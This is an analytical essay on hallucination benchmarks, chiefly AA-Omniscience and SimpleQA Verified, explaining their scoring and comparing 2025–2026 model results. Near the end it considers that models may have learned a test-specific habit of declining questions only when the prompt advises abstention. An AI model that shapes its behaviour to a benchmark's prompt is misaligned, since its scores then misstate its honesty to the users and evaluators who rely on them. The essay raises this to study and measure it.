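SimpleQA Verified is a checked version of SimpleQA. For tests like this, Yona and colleagues recommend tracking both accuracy and attempted accuracy, which correspond to recall and precision in the IDK token study. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40, its accuracy is 40% and its attempted accuracy is 67%. The harmonic mean of the two, a common summary called F1, is 50%.

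*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer without documents or search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

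Another language model sorts the answers into four groups: correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, and 28.0 counts as incorrect. Three scores follow from the counts:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

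hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. This matches the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a confidence target of 50%, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. A rate of 80% means that when a model fails to give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one 80% of the time, not that 80% of all its answers are wrong.

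A model can therefore answer more questions correctly and still guess more often. Three hypothetical models illustrate this. Each answers 100 questions, and no answer is partly correct.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 24 | 36 | 40% | 16 |
| B | 60 | 32 | 8 | 80% | 28 |
| C | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 34 |

Model B gets 20 more questions right than Model A, but it also gets 8 more wrong and guesses on most of the questions it doesn't know. Its index is still higher than A's because the extra correct answers outweigh the extra errors. Model C gets no more questions right than A, but it has the highest index because it declines most of the questions it would get wrong.

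The hallucination rate can mislead on its own. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and an index of 0. That index would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights.

The test also counts a wrong answer as incorrect even if the model hedges, for example by attaching a warning to a wrong year. A response counts as "not attempted" only if it contains no answer. Some of the errors in these figures may therefore not be confident ones.

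### More facts or better awareness of gaps

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues argued that most gains on factual questions had come from teaching models more facts, and few from making models better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. The claim is about models answering short questions with clear answers, without search.

Yona and colleagues plot published SimpleQA Verified results. Most frontier models decline very few questions, so their accuracy on all questions nearly equals their accuracy on the questions they attempt. A few models decline often and make fewer errors, but they also give fewer correct answers. No model in the plot both answers most questions correctly and is rarely wrong. Yona and colleagues attribute this to models' weak ability to distinguish their correct answers from their errors.

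However, the plot has only one point per model, so it shows where each developer set the balance between answering and declining, but not how well the model would separate right answers from wrong ones at another setting. According to the same paper, developers are often unwilling to give up correct answers. A model from such a developer would sit near the diagonal even if it had an excellent internal signal.

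In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, 14 percentage points more than the previous leader, but its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Artificial Analysis took the higher accuracy as a sign of a larger model, because accuracy on the test rises strongly with model size. The later Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*.

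Even then, the models that answered the most questions correctly were not always the best at avoiding wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's early lead on the index to a low hallucination rate, and the high rankings of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a low hallucination rate of 26%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems that pass difficult questions to a search tool.

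By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a clear exception to the claim. Subtracting a model's index from its accuracy gives the percentage of all questions it answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro with an updated accuracy of 56% and an index of 16, so it gave 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 55% and an index of 33, so it gave 22. It gave 18 fewer wrong answers but also one fewer correct answer, so greater knowledge can't explain the improvement.

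GPT-5.5 showed the older pattern a month later. Artificial Analysis gave it the highest accuracy, 57%, but an index of only 20. It therefore gave two more right answers and 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The 4.2% figure for Gemini 4 Carbon

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported in November that Google's newest model had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. The 4.2% rate comes from AA-Omniscience v1.1, a revised, 3,000-question version of the test.

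Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, so Voss probably attached Argon's figure to Carbon. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) also calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Carbon does have the highest net score (the new name for the index), at 54, but that score also reflects knowledge.

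Voss also presents the rate as a share of all questions. Carbon's real share of wrong answers follows from its two published scores. If c and i are the right and wrong answers per 100 questions, then

c − i = 54 and i = 0.11 × (100 − c)

which gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Argon's net score isn't among the top three, so it can be no higher than 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that limits Argon to fewer than 49 right answers.

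The table shows results per 100 questions. Some entries are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or two. The published scores don't separate declined answers from partly correct ones.

| Test and date | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
| Original, November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% |
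| Original, March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49% |
| Original, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Original, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| v1.1, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| v1.1, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | under 49 | 2 to 3 | about half or more | 4% |
| v1.1, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

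The two versions of the test aren't directly comparable because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. But Claude Fable 5.1 scored about the same on both, and a harder test shouldn't make Google's newer models look better. The change of questions is therefore unlikely to explain a fall from about 40 wrong answers to 5.

### What the newer results do to the claim

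Google's progress during 2026 came mostly from models getting better at detecting gaps in their own knowledge. Carbon answers roughly as many questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro did a year earlier, but makes about an eighth as many errors. Excluding partly correct answers, about 93% of Carbon's answers are right, compared with 56% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Carbon also seems to lose fewer correct answers by declining questions than the simulation by Yona and colleagues would predict. Suppose that Carbon, like the simulated system, would have got 75 of 100 questions right if it had answered them all. By declining some, it cut its errors from 25 to about 5 and lost 16 of its 75 correct answers, or 22%. In the simulation, the same cut in errors lost between 28% and 52% of correct answers at the AUROCs typical of published methods.

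The assumed starting point of 75 correct answers is probably too high, since no model on the test gets more than 68 right. If Carbon would have got 68 right by answering every question, it lost only about 14% of them. Nobody outside Google can check this without making the model answer every question. The test may also be easier for a detector than most real use. Its questions are meant for experts, and it may be easy to detect that a model has no information about an obscure regulation, but it could be much harder to judge whether a date it has only partly learned is right.

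The claim that most gains came from knowledge was therefore fair for 2025. It no longer fits Google's models, but it still fits some others, such as Claude Fable 5.1. That model has the highest accuracy on the test, but it gives a wrong answer to more than two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right.

The results don't refute the conjecture that models can't separate truths from errors perfectly, because Carbon still gives about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. The difference between Carbon and Argon also looks like a trade-off, since Carbon gives at least 10 more right answers but 2 or 3 more wrong ones.

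Like the IDK token, better abstention also can't show where a claim came from.

### Possible causes of Google's improvement

Google could have raised the confidence a model needs before it answers. If confidence is a weak signal of correctness, a higher threshold should also remove many correct answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only one per 100. The new model may also have learned more facts, which would hide some of the loss. A higher threshold could therefore explain part of the change but is unlikely to explain all of it.

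Training may have taught the models to use a signal they already had. One way to do this is to reward honest confidence, as RLCR does, but Argon's model card is too general to show whether Google did so. It's also possible that Google changed the architecture without announcing it, though nothing in the published results suggests this.

Longer reasoning is a less likely cause. Argon averages 62,000 tokens per task on the general set of tests in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. But Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucinations and made models less likely to abstain. They also cite work showing that reasoning models express their confidence better, so reasoning could help a model that has learned to act on its uncertainty.

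Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of test. Artificial Analysis now includes the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, a widely cited ranking. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience is worth up to 10 points out of 100, and a low hallucination rate is worth up to 5. Under this formula, Carbon gets about 10.3 points from the test and Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 8.4, although Fable answers more questions correctly. Carbon leads the overall ranking by one point. Kalai and colleagues wanted leaderboards to create this kind of incentive.

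When developers have an incentive to do well on a test, their models may really improve or may only learn a habit that helps on that test. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the higher scores. Some of the questions are public, but Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on public and private questions across 86 models.

The models may have learned to decline hard, short questions when the prompt recommends it. This habit would help equally on public and private questions, so comparing the two can't rule it out. It might disappear when a user asks for a biography without mentioning confidence. Running the same questions without the advice to abstain would help show how far the improvement carries over to other prompts.

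### What developers report themselves

OpenAI has reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims for GPT-5.5 Instant. The percentage alone doesn't show why, because a model can make fewer false claims by knowing more, declining more often or writing less. Prasad and colleagues also reported how many claims their trained model made, which makes their comparison more useful. The AA-Omniscience results for GPT-5.5 can't confirm OpenAI's figure, because they measure answers to short questions and come from a setting with much more reasoning.

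Google's safety report for Argon shows fewer hallucinations, according to Zvi. But Zvi also found that it compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always scores better. The clearest case concerns sycophancy, but the changing baseline makes any single improvement harder to judge. The independent AA-Omniscience results do support a large reduction in wrong answers to short questions.

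Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google claims greater honesty for Carbon, based partly on a test for "unsupported claims". That test differs from AA-Omniscience, where the figure was 11%, so neither result can verify the other. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) notes that only selected users had access to the model at launch, which limited who could repeat either test.

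Yona and colleagues argue that a low error rate for a product with search may reflect good retrieval, even if the model is poor at detecting gaps in its own knowledge. That weakness would appear when a search fails or returns a bad source. AA-Omniscience avoids this problem by excluding search, but its results therefore can't be used to predict how often an assistant will misreport a document it has found. Such misreporting remained common on HalluHard.
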